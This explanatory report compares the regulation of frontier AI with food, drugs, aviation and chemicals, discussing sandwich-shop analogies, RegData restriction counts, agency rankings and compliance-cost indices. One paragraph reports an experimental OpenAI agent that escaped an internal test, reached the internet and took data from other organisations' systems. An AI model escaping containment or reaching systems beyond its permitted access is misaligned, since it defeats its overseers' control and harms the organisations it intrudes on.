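# How strictly is frontier AI regulated compared with food, drugs, aviation and chemicals?

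## What makes one industry more strictly regulated than another?

Regulation is the set of rules that a government imposes on firms, together with the agencies and courts that enforce them. Its strictness varies widely between products. The inventor of a new medicine spends years showing a government agency that it is safe and effective before selling it, while the inventor of a new kind of notebook can sell it as soon as it is printed. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a newer product, and people disagree about how strictly it is regulated compared with others.

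### The sandwich-shop claim

The most common answer compares AI with street food. In *We regulate taco carts more than artificial intelligence* (Times Union, June 2025), Lionel Levine, who teaches and researches AI safety, pointed out that nobody in New York may sell tacos on the street without a licence, a food safety course and a Health Department inspection. He added that a company with enough money and talent could train a model capable of writing malware or drafting legislation "without even writing a safety plan".

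Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compares AI companies to a sandwich shop. In Pioneers of AI's *What it means to be raised by AI*, a 2026 podcast episode, he imagined a health inspector who finds rats in the kitchen before the shop has opened and forbids the owner to sell sandwiches. The owner says he will instead sell AI girlfriends to eleven-year-olds and release a superintelligence that he hopes he can control, and the inspector has to let him. When Tegmark told the story in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* that July, the owner also planned to offer an AI that can make bioweapons for terrorists.

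Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the BBC in October 2026 that a washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI, and that every carton of milk in a grocery store faces rules and inspection (Reuters, *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI*, 2026). Later that month, the law professor Daniel Solove compared AI with tigers in *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King* (2026). He observed that the keeper of a tiger that escapes and mauls someone must pay for the harm, and asked where the equivalent accountability was for AI.

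These similar-sounding claims are about different things. Levine compares what two sellers must do before they start. Tegmark's story is about whether an official has the power to stop a sale. Smith starts with the number of rules and moves on to inspection, and Solove is mostly concerned with who pays afterwards. Tegmark has also made a stronger claim than his sandwich comparison. MIT News quotes him telling the broadcaster CNBC that AI is the only industry that is "completely unregulated". One binding safety rule for AI anywhere in the country would disprove that statement but not the sandwich comparison.

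The comparison between sandwich shops and AI is not quite like for like, because it sets a kitchen against products. A health inspector checks the kitchen, but no agency examines the recipes, and a shop that has passed can introduce a new sandwich without telling anyone. The AI examples are all products: a companion app, a model with dangerous knowledge, and superintelligent robots that nobody has yet built. Health inspectors have no authority over software, but other officials may. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), who compares AI companies with firms that dump chemicals in water, wrote that frontier models "are not exempt from the laws already on the books", though she also wants Congress to do more. PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) reported that state attorneys general already use consumer protection, privacy and professional licensing laws against AI businesses. General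 laws like these also apply to sandwich shops, so anyone who counts them for AI has to count them for food as well.

### Six dimensions of stringency

Stringency here means how much the law requires of a maker and how firmly those requirements are enforced. It has at least six dimensions, and an industry can rank high on one and low on another.

The most obvious factor is the volume and detail of the rules. Washing machines, for example, are subject to many rules, covering matters such as wiring insulation and door locks. Researchers often measure volume with a restriction count, the number of words such as "shall" and "must" in a body of regulation. But length can be a misleading measure of strictness. Solove mentions the Big Cat Public Safety Act, in which Congress banned private ownership of tigers outside accredited zoos, with an exception for existing owners. A ban takes only a sentence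 or two, but it restricts a would-be owner more than detailed rules on cage dimensions would.

When people compare AI with medicines, they usually have in mind whether a maker needs permission before selling. A new prescription drug needs premarket approval, so a pharmacy cannot stock it until a regulator has agreed. Premarket notification is a weaker requirement, under which the maker must tell the regulator before selling but may go ahead unless the regulator acts. If the regulator does nothing, a product that needs approval stays off the market and its maker loses sales while it waits, whereas a product that needs only notification can be sold. A slow or understaffed agency may therefore let through products it should have stopped under notification, rather than hold back products it should have allowed, as it may under approval.

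A licence is permission given to a firm, a site or a person. A driving licence, for example, certifies the driver but not the car. Levine's taco seller needs a licence and a course, but the tacos need no approval. In AI, Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes that engineers should need a licence to build commercial products, and that the profession should set its own technical and ethical standards and police its members, much as doctors do. This would make licensing in the industry much stricter, even if no model needed a regulator's approval.

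Strictness depends partly on inspection, which Tegmark's example of the rats illustrates. An inspector may visit a restaurant only once, before it opens, or may arrive unannounced at any time while it operates. Regulation is stricter when inspectors come more often, can examine more and can close the business on the spot. Inspectors must also be able to recognise a problem. Anyone can identify a rat, but a dangerous capability in an AI model may show up only under the right test, and the tests are still under development.

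How well a penalty deters firms from breaking a rule depends on both its size and the chance that it is imposed. A firm that gains an amount *G* by breaking a rule, and faces a fine *F* with probability *p*, has a financial reason to comply only if *p* × *F* is greater than *G*. If skipping a safety test saves $1 million and the regulator detects one breach in twenty, the fine must exceed $20 million to outweigh the saving. A law with a large maximum fine and no investigators can therefore deter less than a modest fine that is nearly always imposed. The same logic applies to recalls, closures and prison terms, though they complicate the calculation.

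The last dimension is liability for harm. Unlike with a penalty, the victim brings the case and receives the money. In ordinary negligence law, the injured person must show that the other side was careless. Strict liability removes that requirement. For example, someone who keeps a tiger must pay for injuries it causes even if the cage was sound, and many legal systems hold makers of defective products liable on a similar basis.

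Whether AI is more or less strictly regulated than food therefore depends on what one measures and, where the measures disagree, on how much weight each deserves. A composite index combines several measures into a single score by scaling, weighting and adding them, but whoever builds the index chooses the weights.

### Before harm and after it

Permission and licensing requirements apply before anyone is hurt, while liability applies afterwards. Inspections and penalties can come before or after harm. For example, a driver can get a speeding ticket without having hit anything, and a regulator can fine a company after a disaster.

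Rules that apply before a product is released have a major advantage because they can change its design. Tegmark suggested in his Pioneers of AI interview that if AI models had to pass something like a clinical trial, run by outsiders with no conflict of interest, companies would remove advanced virology from the training data of their public models because they would know that a model containing it would fail. They could then sell a separate, more expensive version to vetted laboratories. His prediction assumes that the examiners would know what to look for. Such rules also burden every maker, including the careful ones.

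Liability can influence design too, since a firm that expects to pay for accidents will spend money on avoiding them, and the regulator need not foresee every danger. But liability works only if victims can win and the firm can pay. Sharma doubts that victims can win, noting that plaintiffs have had little success against technology companies in court. She is hardly more hopeful about regulators, who she thinks lack the agility and expertise to solve the problem alone. Solove gives reason to doubt that the firm can pay. He cites the filing for the public share sale of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which the company warns investors that insurers, and potentially the insurance industry as a whole, may not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company cannot lose more than it has, so beyond a certain size of disaster, further harm does not increase the threat of damages.

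### Law on paper, law in practice and what it costs

A strict law may have little effect if the regulator lacks inspectors or the will to send them, and a weak law can be applied strictly. Tegmark cites thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960, as a danger that regulation fixed, but the American case was less simple than he suggests. Under the drug law of 1938, an application took effect automatically after a set period unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected, which was on paper closer to notification than to approval. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who received the thalidomide application, kept sending it back as incomplete, and the drug never went on general sale in the United States. Congress did not require positive approval until 1962, after the scandal.

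In AI, too, legal requirements differ from actual practice. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers, Reuters reports. A count of legal duties would miss this testing. Treating it as equal to a drug trial would be just as wrong, because developers can withdraw, and Britain's AI minister has said only that the government would consider regulation if the present system proved insufficient.

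Strictness is also easy to confuse with two of its effects: the regulatory burden, meaning the money, time and choices that people give up to follow the rules, and the protection that the public gets in return. A larger burden does not always bring more protection. A form that takes a month to complete may prevent no accidents, while a seat belt costs little and saves many lives. Tegmark argues that good rules can even benefit the industry that resisted them. He says that car sales soared after seat belt laws and that drug companies prosper because clinical trials made people trust their products. The argument from trust is plausible, but car sales may have risen for other reasons, such as growing incomes.

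The burden of regulation also depends on a firm's size. A compliance programme that costs $5 million a year would bankrupt a small start-up but barely affect a company with billions in revenue. This is one reason people are suspicious when large AI developers call for regulation. Reuters notes the debate over whether some of these developers want rules that would preserve their lead.

### What frontier AI is, and where the product ends

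Lawmakers usually define frontier AI by the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in its most heavily regulated class of general-purpose models. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would ordinarily count as a frontier model in the EU but not in California. Lawmakers favor this measure because developers can estimate it before training begins. But it only approximates what a model can do, and as training methods improve, developers can build more capable models with the same amount of computation.

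Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, the documents developers publish to explain how they assess and limit severe risks.

Few companies make frontier AI models, and it is easier to identify them than to define exactly what they make. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the leading Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

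Training produces a model, which is a very large file of numbers. The developer can keep the file on its own machines or publish it for anyone to download, but it cannot recall copies once others have them. The developer also builds a service around the model, with instructions, filters, tools and user accounts, all of which may change from week to week under the same name. Drugs offer no close parallel, because a tablet does not change after it leaves the factory. Other firms build products on top of the service. The companion app in Tegmark's story might come from a small business that rents its model from a large one, in which case a rule about protecting children could bind the app's seller, the model's developer or both.

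An AI company can also cause harm without selling anything. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an experimental agent, an AI system that pursues a task through its own series of actions, had broken out of an internal test. Max Tegmark told Democracy Now! that it worked for four and a half days, reached the open internet and got into the systems of four other organisations. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the agent took data from it. Because no customer had bought the agent, a rule modelled on drug approval and triggered by the first sale would not have covered it, although a licence for the laboratory or a duty to pay for damage might have. How strictly regulated AI looks therefore depends partly on whether one examines the model, the service or the firm.

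### The four industries for comparison

This report compares AI with food, drugs, aviation and chemicals, all of which already come up in the debate over AI regulation. Tegmark wants governments to treat AI companies like restaurants and drug makers, and Warren compares AI with chemicals. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called on governments to register AI developers and regulate them much as they do pharmaceutical companies and aircraft manufacturers.

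Food, drugs, aviation and chemicals differ in ways that make them useful comparisons. Food businesses are numerous and easy to start, and the law relies heavily on inspecting them. Drug regulation relies mainly on approving each product. Aviation regulation combines approval of the aircraft with licences for the people who fly and repair it. Chemicals can harm people who never bought the product and may live far from the factory, which is perhaps the problem closest to the fears about frontier AI. All four industries have been regulated for decades, long enough to have a record of enforcement as well as statutes.

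Governments regulate food, drugs, aviation and chemicals closely because their products have killed people, so these industries are not a fair sample of the economy. Furniture, video games or office software would provide a much lower standard for comparison. An industry could be the least regulated of these four and frontier AI, and still face more rules than most businesses do.

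## What do counts of rules show?

The simplest way to compare how strictly a government regulates different industries is to count the rules for each one. A count is easy to make and check. American researchers first counted pages of rules, and now also count individual commands, using software to estimate which industries each command affects.

### Counting pages

US federal agencies publish new and proposed rules in the Federal Register, a daily journal. The Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) collects the rules in force, in 50 titles arranged by subject. *RegData* (Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin, 2014) describes the Register as roughly the flow of regulation and the Code as the stock.

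The Code of Federal Regulations grew from 54,834 pages in 1970 to 188,343 in 2021, according to official figures from the Federal Register (2023). The Register's annual page count reached a record in 2024, then fell by 43 percent in 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office. *Chapter 3* of the yearly regulation survey by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, gives 106,109 pages for 2024 and 60,917 for 2025. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration’s First Year with RegStats* (2026) gives slightly higher totals of 107,262 and 61,584.

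Most rules from earlier years were still in the Code at the end of 2025, so businesses did not have 43 percent fewer rules to follow. The Register also grows when agencies loosen rules, because they must publish the change and their reasons for it. A rule from Trump's first term that relaxed fuel economy standards for cars ran to 1,105 pages. Other pages carry announcements of public meetings and legal settlements, and Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin note that the Register has occasionally contained hundreds of blank pages.

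The Code is a better guide, since it gets shorter when agencies repeal rules, but its length is still a poor measure of strictness. Between 1997 and 2012 the title on wildlife and fisheries averaged 2.4 million words, almost as many as the 2.5 million in the title on food and drugs, though few people would say that American law regulates fishing about as strictly as medicines. The titles also do not match industries. A shipowner may have to follow rules in the titles on shipping, navigation and transportation, so the length of any one title does not measure how much shipping is regulated.

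### How RegData works

In 2012 researchers at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, launched RegData. The database counts commands instead of pages and assigns them to industries, and it has become the standard source for restriction counts. *Census of Regulatory Restrictions* (Ampaabeng, McLaughlin and Powers, 2022) reports that more than 20 peer-reviewed publications have used it as a main source of data.

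RegData's software searches the CFR for five terms: "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited". It counts each occurrence as one restriction. Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin chose these terms because the people who draft regulations usually use them to create a duty or a ban.

Working out whom a restriction affects is harder, since many rules do not name an industry. RegData takes its list of industries from the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), which gives broad sectors two-digit codes and narrower industries codes of up to six digits. Crop production is 111, for example, and apple orchards are 111331. An algorithm estimates the probability that each text is relevant to each industry.

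The first version of the algorithm relied on keywords, as its inventors explained in The Regulatory Review's *A New Way to Measure Industry-Level Regulation*. A paragraph that often mentioned "petrochemical", for example, scored high for petrochemical manufacturing. Later versions learn from examples. *RegData U.S. 4.1 User's Guide* (McLaughlin, Nelson and Powers, 2022) describes how the team searched 106,966 proposed and final rules for industry names. The team trained a statistical model on the rules that contained these names, so that it could identify the phrases that tend to go with each industry, and then ran the model on the whole CFR.

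The final step is to multiply and add. Let *rₚ* be the number of restrictions in text *p*, and let *qₚᵢ* be the estimated probability that text *p* is relevant to industry *i*. The industry's score is then

*Rᵢ* = Σₚ (*rₚ* × *qₚᵢ*)

where the sum runs over every text in the CFR. Recent versions treat each "part" of the CFR, a subdivision that usually covers a single programme, as one text. *The Interdependence of Hierarchical Institutions* (2019), a study of regulation and job creation, uses the same formula.

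Suppose that the entire Code consisted of two paragraphs. The first tells factories how to store solvents and contains 8 restrictions. The algorithm puts its relevance at 0.9 for chemical makers and 0.1 for airlines. The second covers flammable liquids carried by air and contains 20 restrictions, with a relevance of 0.3 for chemical makers and 0.8 for airlines. The scores are:

- Chemical makers: (8 × 0.9) + (20 × 0.3) = 7.2 + 6 = 13.2
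- Airlines: (8 × 0.1) + (20 × 0.8) = 0.8 + 16 = 16.8

The two scores add up to 30, although the Code contains only 28 restrictions, because a paragraph can count towards several industries. Adding up the scores of different industries therefore doesn't give the total amount of regulation.

An error in the probabilities can also change the ranking. If the algorithm had put the second paragraph's relevance to chemical makers at 0.6, their score would have been 19.2 and they would have overtaken the airlines. Such errors are common. For version 5.0, McLaughlin, Gilbert and colleagues switched to a language model, trained it on part of a collection of about 34,000 labelled documents and tested it on the rest (*RegData U.S. 5.0 User's Guide*, 2023). Averaged across industries, the model found only half of the documents relevant to an industry, and about a third of those it marked as relevant were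 not. Its mean F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error and would be 100 percent for a perfect model, was 56.2 percent. The older model in version 4.1 had a median F1 score of 74 percent, but only for the 54 three-digit industries that passed a quality filter.

### Which industries score highest

In 2021 QuantGov, the project that publishes RegData, issued a table ranking industries by their number of restrictions in 2017. Chemical manufacturing comes first with 102,719, and petroleum and coal products second with 93,400. Lenders are third with 64,249, followed by education (57,039), waste management (54,574) and air transportation (53,550). An earlier Mercatus Center list, for 2014, put petroleum and coal products first.

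The newest edition, RegData 6.0, covers years up to 2025 and divides the economy finely enough to separate drugs from other chemicals and aircraft from cars, but QuantGov distributes it as a bulk data file rather than a ranking. Industries can be compared within a single version using RegData 4.0, but only at the three-digit level and as averages over many years. These averages are lower than the 2017 figures, partly because the Code used to be shorter.

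| Industry | Includes | Average restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical manufacturing | Drugs, pesticides, industrial chemicals | 64,575 |
| Air transportation | Airlines | 42,829 |
| Animal production and aquaculture | Livestock and fish farms | 32,114 |
| Transportation equipment manufacturing | Aircraft, cars, ships | 25,914 |
| Motion pictures and sound recording | Film and music companies | 11,996 |
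| Food manufacturing | Food factories | 9,702 |
| Computer and electronic products | Computers, chips | 1,161 |
| Data processing and hosting | Cloud and web hosting | 317 |

In the table, chemical makers face about 200 times as many restrictions as data processing firms, and food factories face about 30 times as many. Even a poor classifier is unlikely to produce differences that large through error alone, so federal agencies have probably written far more rules for chemicals, aviation and food than for computing.

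Smaller differences are less reliable. Film and music companies score higher than food factories. Copyright and royalty rules may well be long, but they regulate payments rather than safety. Education ranks fourth in the 2017 table, perhaps because many federal rules set conditions for grants and student loans. Those rules apply to colleges that take the money, unlike a safety requirement that a firm must meet before it can sell anything.

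The results become odder in narrower industries. McLaughlin, Nelson and Sherouse found in *Regulatory Accumulation in the Manufacturing Sector* that makers of gum and wood chemicals had over 92,000 restrictions and makers of dyes and pigments over 85,000. They called the high rank of inks and dyes unexpected and suggested that it might reflect how many products contain them. Another possibility is that the algorithm assigns most rules about chemicals to every branch of the chemical industry, including branches that don't handle the substance in question. In that case a separate score for pharmaceuticals would be a poor measure of drug regulation in particular.

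### Ranking agencies instead of industries

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, combined restriction counts with other evidence in April 2024. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, wanted to find agencies whose experience might be useful to a future AI regulator. They scored US federal agencies on five measures:

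- **Intensiveness:** the number of restrictions in the agency's regulations, from RegData.
- **Expertise:** the share of its staff with a doctorate.
- **Enforcement:** the number and size of its large fines since 2000 against companies now in the S&P 500, an index of big American firms.
- **Risk assessment:** how often terms for assessing risk appear in its regulations.
- **Uncertainty assessment:** how often terms for analysing uncertainty appear there.

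They also tried to measure attention to rare disasters, which may be the feature most relevant to frontier AI, but dropped the results as invalid. The table gives percentile ranks for four agencies. A rank of 98 means the agency scored higher than about 98 percent of agencies with data.

| Agency | Intensiveness | Expertise | Enforcement | Risk | Uncertainty | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
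| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 100 | 96 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | 97 | 88 | 48 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 98 | no data | 90 | 95 | 0 | 97 |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 98 | no data | 78 | 94 | 98 | 96 |

All four agencies come near the top, but the percentiles don't show how far ahead the EPA is. On a scale that preserves the distances between agencies, the EPA scores 1, the next agency, the Federal Reserve, scores 0.54, and the average is 0.03. Some of that lead must come from the breadth of the EPA's work, since it writes rules for nearly every industry that pollutes. A high total for an agency therefore does not mean that any one firm it regulates faces more demands than a drug company does under the FDA.

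Two of the lowest scores show how the measures can mislead. The NRC is only at the 48th percentile for enforcement, but it also licenses nuclear reactors and can order them to shut down, which may matter more to an operator than a fine. The FDA is at the bottom for uncertainty, although clinical trials are meant to reduce uncertainty about whether a drug is safe and works. Its regulations evidently address uncertainty using words that aren't on the researchers' list.

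When Anderson-Samways and colleagues scored individual regulations on the three text-based measures, the highest-scoring FDA regulation was Part 101 of Title 21, which covers food labelling. Drug approval rules scored lower, although drug approval is the FDA's best-known power and the one that advocates of stricter AI rules most often want to copy. This makes sense for a word count, because labelling rules must specify type sizes, serving sizes and the exact wording of many claims, and each detail needs its own "shall" or "must".

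Anderson-Samways and colleagues warn that their results are neither definitive rankings nor endorsements of any agency's approach. They note that the FDA usually makes companies stop selling dangerous products instead of fining them, which their enforcement measure does not capture. They add that the wording of the CFR may not reflect what an agency does from day to day. Interviews with five experts gave some support for the measures, but the researchers call this evidence far from conclusive. They intended the ranking only as a way to choose agencies to study, and it was reasonable for that purpose.

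### What a restriction count leaves out

RegData's main weakness is that it treats every restriction as equal. A "must" that requires a line of small print on a label counts as much as one that requires ten years of clinical trials. *Measuring Regulatory Barriers Using Annual Reports of Firms* (2023) argues that researchers generally cannot judge how strict regulations are from their text, because understanding the text requires deep knowledge of how an industry works in a particular country. Simkovic and Zhang, who built an alternative index from labour costs, add in *Measuring Regulation* that industries differ greatly in the form, content and enforcement of their rules.

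The five search terms also catch some phrases that restrict nobody outside government and miss others that do. A search for "required" picks up the sentence "no permit is required". A rule that an agency "shall publish" a list each year counts as a restriction, although it binds only the agency. But aviation regulations often begin a ban with "No person may", as in the rule against flying an aircraft that is not airworthy. That phrase contains none of the five terms, so the count for aviation is probably too low.

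Lists cause a similar problem. If a rule listed six things that a factory must do as bullet points, the original method counted only one restriction. Version 4.0 added a second method that looks for duties in lists. This change probably explains much of the difference between the 1,078,213 federal restrictions that Ampaabeng and colleagues report for 2019 and the 1,321,041 in version 5.0 for 2021. Federal restrictions had been growing by about 1 percent a year or less, so a real increase of more than a fifth in two years is implausible. McLaughlin, Gilbert and colleagues warn researchers not to mix industry data from version 5.0 with data from earlier versions.

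Comparisons between countries show how much these counts depend on drafting. In 2019 Australia had 233,400 national restrictions and Canada had 87,525, but Australian regulation is unlikely to have been more than two and a half times as strict. Sentences in Canadian regulations average 69 words, against 30 in Australia's, and a long sentence can impose several duties with a single "shall".

Larger places also tend to have more rules. ProMarket reports a correlation of 0.76 between a US state's population and its number of restrictions. Dividing by population, as Ampaabeng and colleagues do for countries, does not make the counts comparable, because a ban on selling untested medicines is just as strict in a country of 300 million people as in one of 30 million.

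Agencies can reduce the count without relaxing any requirements. Between 2021 and 2022 the federal total fell by 5,606, a rare decline. McLaughlin, Gilbert and colleagues traced most of it to two EPA actions that moved requirements out of the CFR and into separate documents. Agencies often give such documents legal force by referring to them in a regulation, a practice called incorporation by reference. A manufacturer must still follow the requirements, but RegData no longer counts them. About 6.4 percent of CFR parts refer to such documents, and the EPA, the Coast Guard and the Department of Transportation use them most.

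The federal version of RegData covers regulations but not Acts of Congress, so it omits the ban on selling a new drug without approval. It also leaves out state and local law, which matters a lot for food. The health inspector in Tegmark's sandwich-shop story would work for a city, county or state, so a federal count would miss most of the rules the inspector enforces. The CFR also excludes guidance documents, in which agencies explain how they want firms to behave. Executive orders mainly instruct agencies rather than companies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute complains that no official archive adequately covers guidance or executive orders.

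Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin have acknowledged that RegData is imperfect, writing in The Regulatory Review that anyone who wants the true measure "will have to read the entire CFR". They argue that it improves on page counts, that it allows comparisons between industries for the first time, and that anyone can inspect or change the method. They expected lobbyists to exploit the numbers and invited sceptics to check them. Industry groups do use the numbers. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, cites the more than 100,000 restrictions on its members as evidence of a heavy burden.

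Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin (2017), in the journal version of *RegData*, also tested the measure against known episodes of regulation and deregulation, and against an existing comparison of industries. The first test supports using RegData to follow one industry over time. For example, the number of restrictions on banks should rise when Congress passes a major banking law, and differences in drafting between banking and aviation do not affect that comparison. But ranking industries by strictness would work only if restrictions in different industries were roughly equally demanding. The example of food labelling and drug approval suggests that this is not true even within a single agency.

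### Why frontier AI scores near zero

NAICS has no category for AI, so no published RegData ranking includes it. The work of OpenAI and Anthropic partly resembles software publishing, which shares a three-digit category with newspapers and books, and partly resembles data processing and hosting, which averages 317 restrictions. That figure covers decades of ordinary computing businesses, so it doesn't measure how heavily AI is regulated. A count for frontier AI alone would probably be close to zero, because federal agencies have issued hardly any binding regulations specifically for it.

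General federal rules on matters such as advertising, employment and exports apply to AI developers, but RegData spreads such rules over many industries, and few of the rules mention AI models. RegData's federal count excludes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, as well as the rules of the European Union and China. QuantGov publishes separate data on the states, but its latest edition covers 2023, before any of the three state laws existed.

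A score near zero would still reflect a real difference in regulation. The CFR specifies what forces an aircraft passenger seat must withstand in a crash, but it doesn't specify which dangerous capabilities an AI developer must test for, or what result would make a model too risky to release. Federal agencies have spent decades writing technical requirements for food, drugs, aircraft and chemicals, and have produced nothing comparable for frontier models.

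The score would not measure how much power the government has over a developer, and it could stay the same after a drastic change in the law. If an agency adopted the regulation "No person may release a frontier model without the agency's approval," frontier AI would need premarket approval, as new drugs do. RegData's count would not change, because the sentence contains none of the five terms.

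## What do compliance costs and country indices show?

A rule that adds nothing to the restriction count, such as a one-sentence requirement to get an agency's approval, can still force developers to hire people to prepare applications and answer questions. Some economists therefore measure regulation by what firms spend on compliance. Others use questionnaires to score countries' laws, and researchers have recently begun to do this for AI.

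### Measuring regulation by staff

In 2019, Simkovic and Zhang published an index based on the pay of lawyers, compliance officers and other staff who do regulatory work. They assume a firm keeps spending on such staff until an extra dollar would save less than a dollar in fines and lawsuits. Tougher rules, larger penalties and stricter enforcement should therefore raise this spending, as should state laws and court decisions, which RegData's federal count omits.

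The index combines two sets of US government data. The first is O\*NET, a Department of Labor database that lists about 22 tasks for each occupation and rates each task's importance. Simkovic and Zhang searched 19,612 task descriptions for words such as "compliance", "safety" and "law". After removing false matches, such as computer "codes", they had 833 regulatory tasks. They then calculated the share of each occupation made up of these tasks, which is 45 percent for lawyers and 36 percent for compliance officers. They kept only the 20 occupations with a share above 20 percent. The second is a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of about 1.2 million workplaces, which shows how many people each industry employs in each occupation and what they earn.

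Let *sⱼ* be the regulatory share of occupation *j*, *nᵢⱼ* the number of people in that occupation in industry *i*, and *wᵢⱼ* their average wage. The index is the percentage of the industry's labour costs that pays for regulatory work:

*Indexᵢ* = 100 × Σⱼ (*sⱼ* × *nᵢⱼ* × *wᵢⱼ*) ÷ Σⱼ (*nᵢⱼ* × *wᵢⱼ*)

Simkovic and Zhang give the example of an industry with two workers. The first earns $20 an hour and does no regulatory work. The second earns $40 an hour and has two tasks, a regulatory task and a non-regulatory task that is three times as important. The regulatory task therefore makes up a quarter of the second worker's job, or $10 of the hourly pay. The two workers together earn $60 an hour, so the index is 100 × 10 ÷ 60, or about 17 percent.

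Real industries score much lower. The average between 2002 and 2016 was 0.17 percent, and 81 industries scored zero in 2016. The table shows some of the 15 highest scores for that year.

| Rank | Industry | Share of labour costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stock and commodity exchanges | 3.21% |
| 2 | Oil and gas producers | 1.89% |
| 3 | Companies that rent out patents, trademarks and similar assets | 1.70% |
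| 4 | Insurers | 1.67% |
| 8 | Electric power | 1.16% |
| 13 | Research and development firms | 0.96% |
| 14 | Drug manufacturers | 0.89% |
| 15 | Banks and other deposit-taking lenders | 0.86% |

Food and aircraft manufacturers are not in the top 15, and drug makers rank well below companies that rent out patents and trademarks. Those companies probably score high because they employ many lawyers to write and enforce contracts, which has little to do with safety rules. Drug makers may score too low because much of the work that drug regulation requires takes place in clinical trials, and the 20 occupations don't include the doctors and scientists who run them.

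### How the index performed in tests

Simkovic and Zhang tested their index, and compared it with RegData, on three events that clearly loosened or tightened regulation. For the two events in the oil and gas industry, their control group was refineries, gas distributors and makers of basic chemicals, which buy a lot of oil and gas.

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 exempted oil and gas producers from several environmental rules, including most federal regulation of hydraulic fracturing. By 2008 the industry had cut its spending on regulatory work by $56 million, while the control industries had increased theirs by $40 million. RegData's count for oil and gas still went up. Exemptions add text to the rules, so a word count can rise when an industry is deregulated.

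In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig working for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill up to then. The government responded with stricter offshore drilling rules. Oil and gas companies spent $212 million more on regulatory work in 2014 than in 2010, while spending in the control industries fell by $11.5 million. RegData's count for oil and gas also rose, but the rise was indistinguishable from that in the control industries.

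RegData did better on the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Both measures rose more for finance than for real estate, the control industry. Financial firms' spending on regulatory work grew from $4.42 billion in 2011 to $6.64 billion in 2016. Within finance, however, the labour-cost index rose most for lenders and exchanges, as legal scholars would have expected, while RegData rose sharply for insurers, although the Act had little practical effect on them.

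These results are good evidence that the labour-cost index can detect changes within an industry, though its inventors chose the events. They don't show that the index can rank industries, and the same limit applies to the evidence for RegData. The two measures' rankings barely match. In Simkovic and Zhang's data, the measures are positively correlated, but one explains only about 3 percent of the variation in the other.

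### Compliance as a share of wages

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) rebuilt the 2019 index using confidential data on individual workplaces instead of published industry totals. It counted regulatory tasks in about a third of all occupations, rather than only 20 occupations. It found that between 2002 and 2014 the average firm spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on regulatory work by a conservative definition, and 3.33 percent by a broad one that includes tax compliance.

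The conservative definition gives a national total of $79 billion for 2014. The broad one gives $239 billion, or $289 billion with equipment, though these two totals also include law firms and other businesses that sell compliance services. For comparison, businesses paid $353 billion in income taxes that year. Most of the gap between $79 billion and $289 billion comes from different definitions of regulatory work, so the cost of regulation is uncertain even for industries with decades of data.

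Trebbi and colleagues also explain why the index reflects enforcement as well as the rules themselves. Suppose that a firm employs *R* compliance workers at a wage of *w*, the law makes demands of size *D*, and an inspector comes with probability *p*. If the fine is *D* ÷ *R*, so that it shrinks as the firm does more to comply, the firm wants to minimise

*wR* + *pD* ÷ *R*

The cheapest choice is *R* = √(*pD* ÷ *w*). The firm would double its compliance staff if inspections became four times as likely or if the law became four times as demanding. Low spending can therefore mean either that the law requires little or that inspections are unlikely.

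The newer index uses much the same broad industry categories as the RegData averages in the previous section, so the two are easy to compare. Trebbi and colleagues list only the top 25 industries, the lowest of which scores 2.11 percent.

| Industry | Average restrictions (RegData) | Regulatory share of labour costs |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical manufacturing, including drugs | 64,575 | 3.27% |
| Air transportation | 42,829 | Not in top 25 |
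| Transportation equipment, including aircraft | 25,914 | 2.47% |
| Food manufacturing | 9,702 | Not in top 25 |
| Computer and electronic products | 1,161 | 2.62% |
| Data processing and hosting | 317 | Not in top 25 |

Chemical makers come near the top on both measures, which is some evidence that they are heavily regulated. They have more than 50 times as many restrictions as computer makers, but their compliance share is only 25 percent higher. Computer makers even have a higher compliance share than aircraft and car makers. Bus, taxi and other ground passenger transport has the highest share, 3.93 percent, perhaps because obeying traffic regulations is part of a bus driver's job description.

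In the index, firms with about 500 employees spend a share of wages on compliance that is 47 percent higher than the smallest firms' share and 18 percent higher than the largest firms' share. Many rules exempt small businesses, and large companies can spread the cost of specialists over more employees. This partly supports the suspicion that regulation protects big AI developers, since their medium-sized competitors might spend a larger share of wages on compliance. The data can't show whether regulation also protects them from start-ups, because start-ups that gave up because of the rules are missing from the data.

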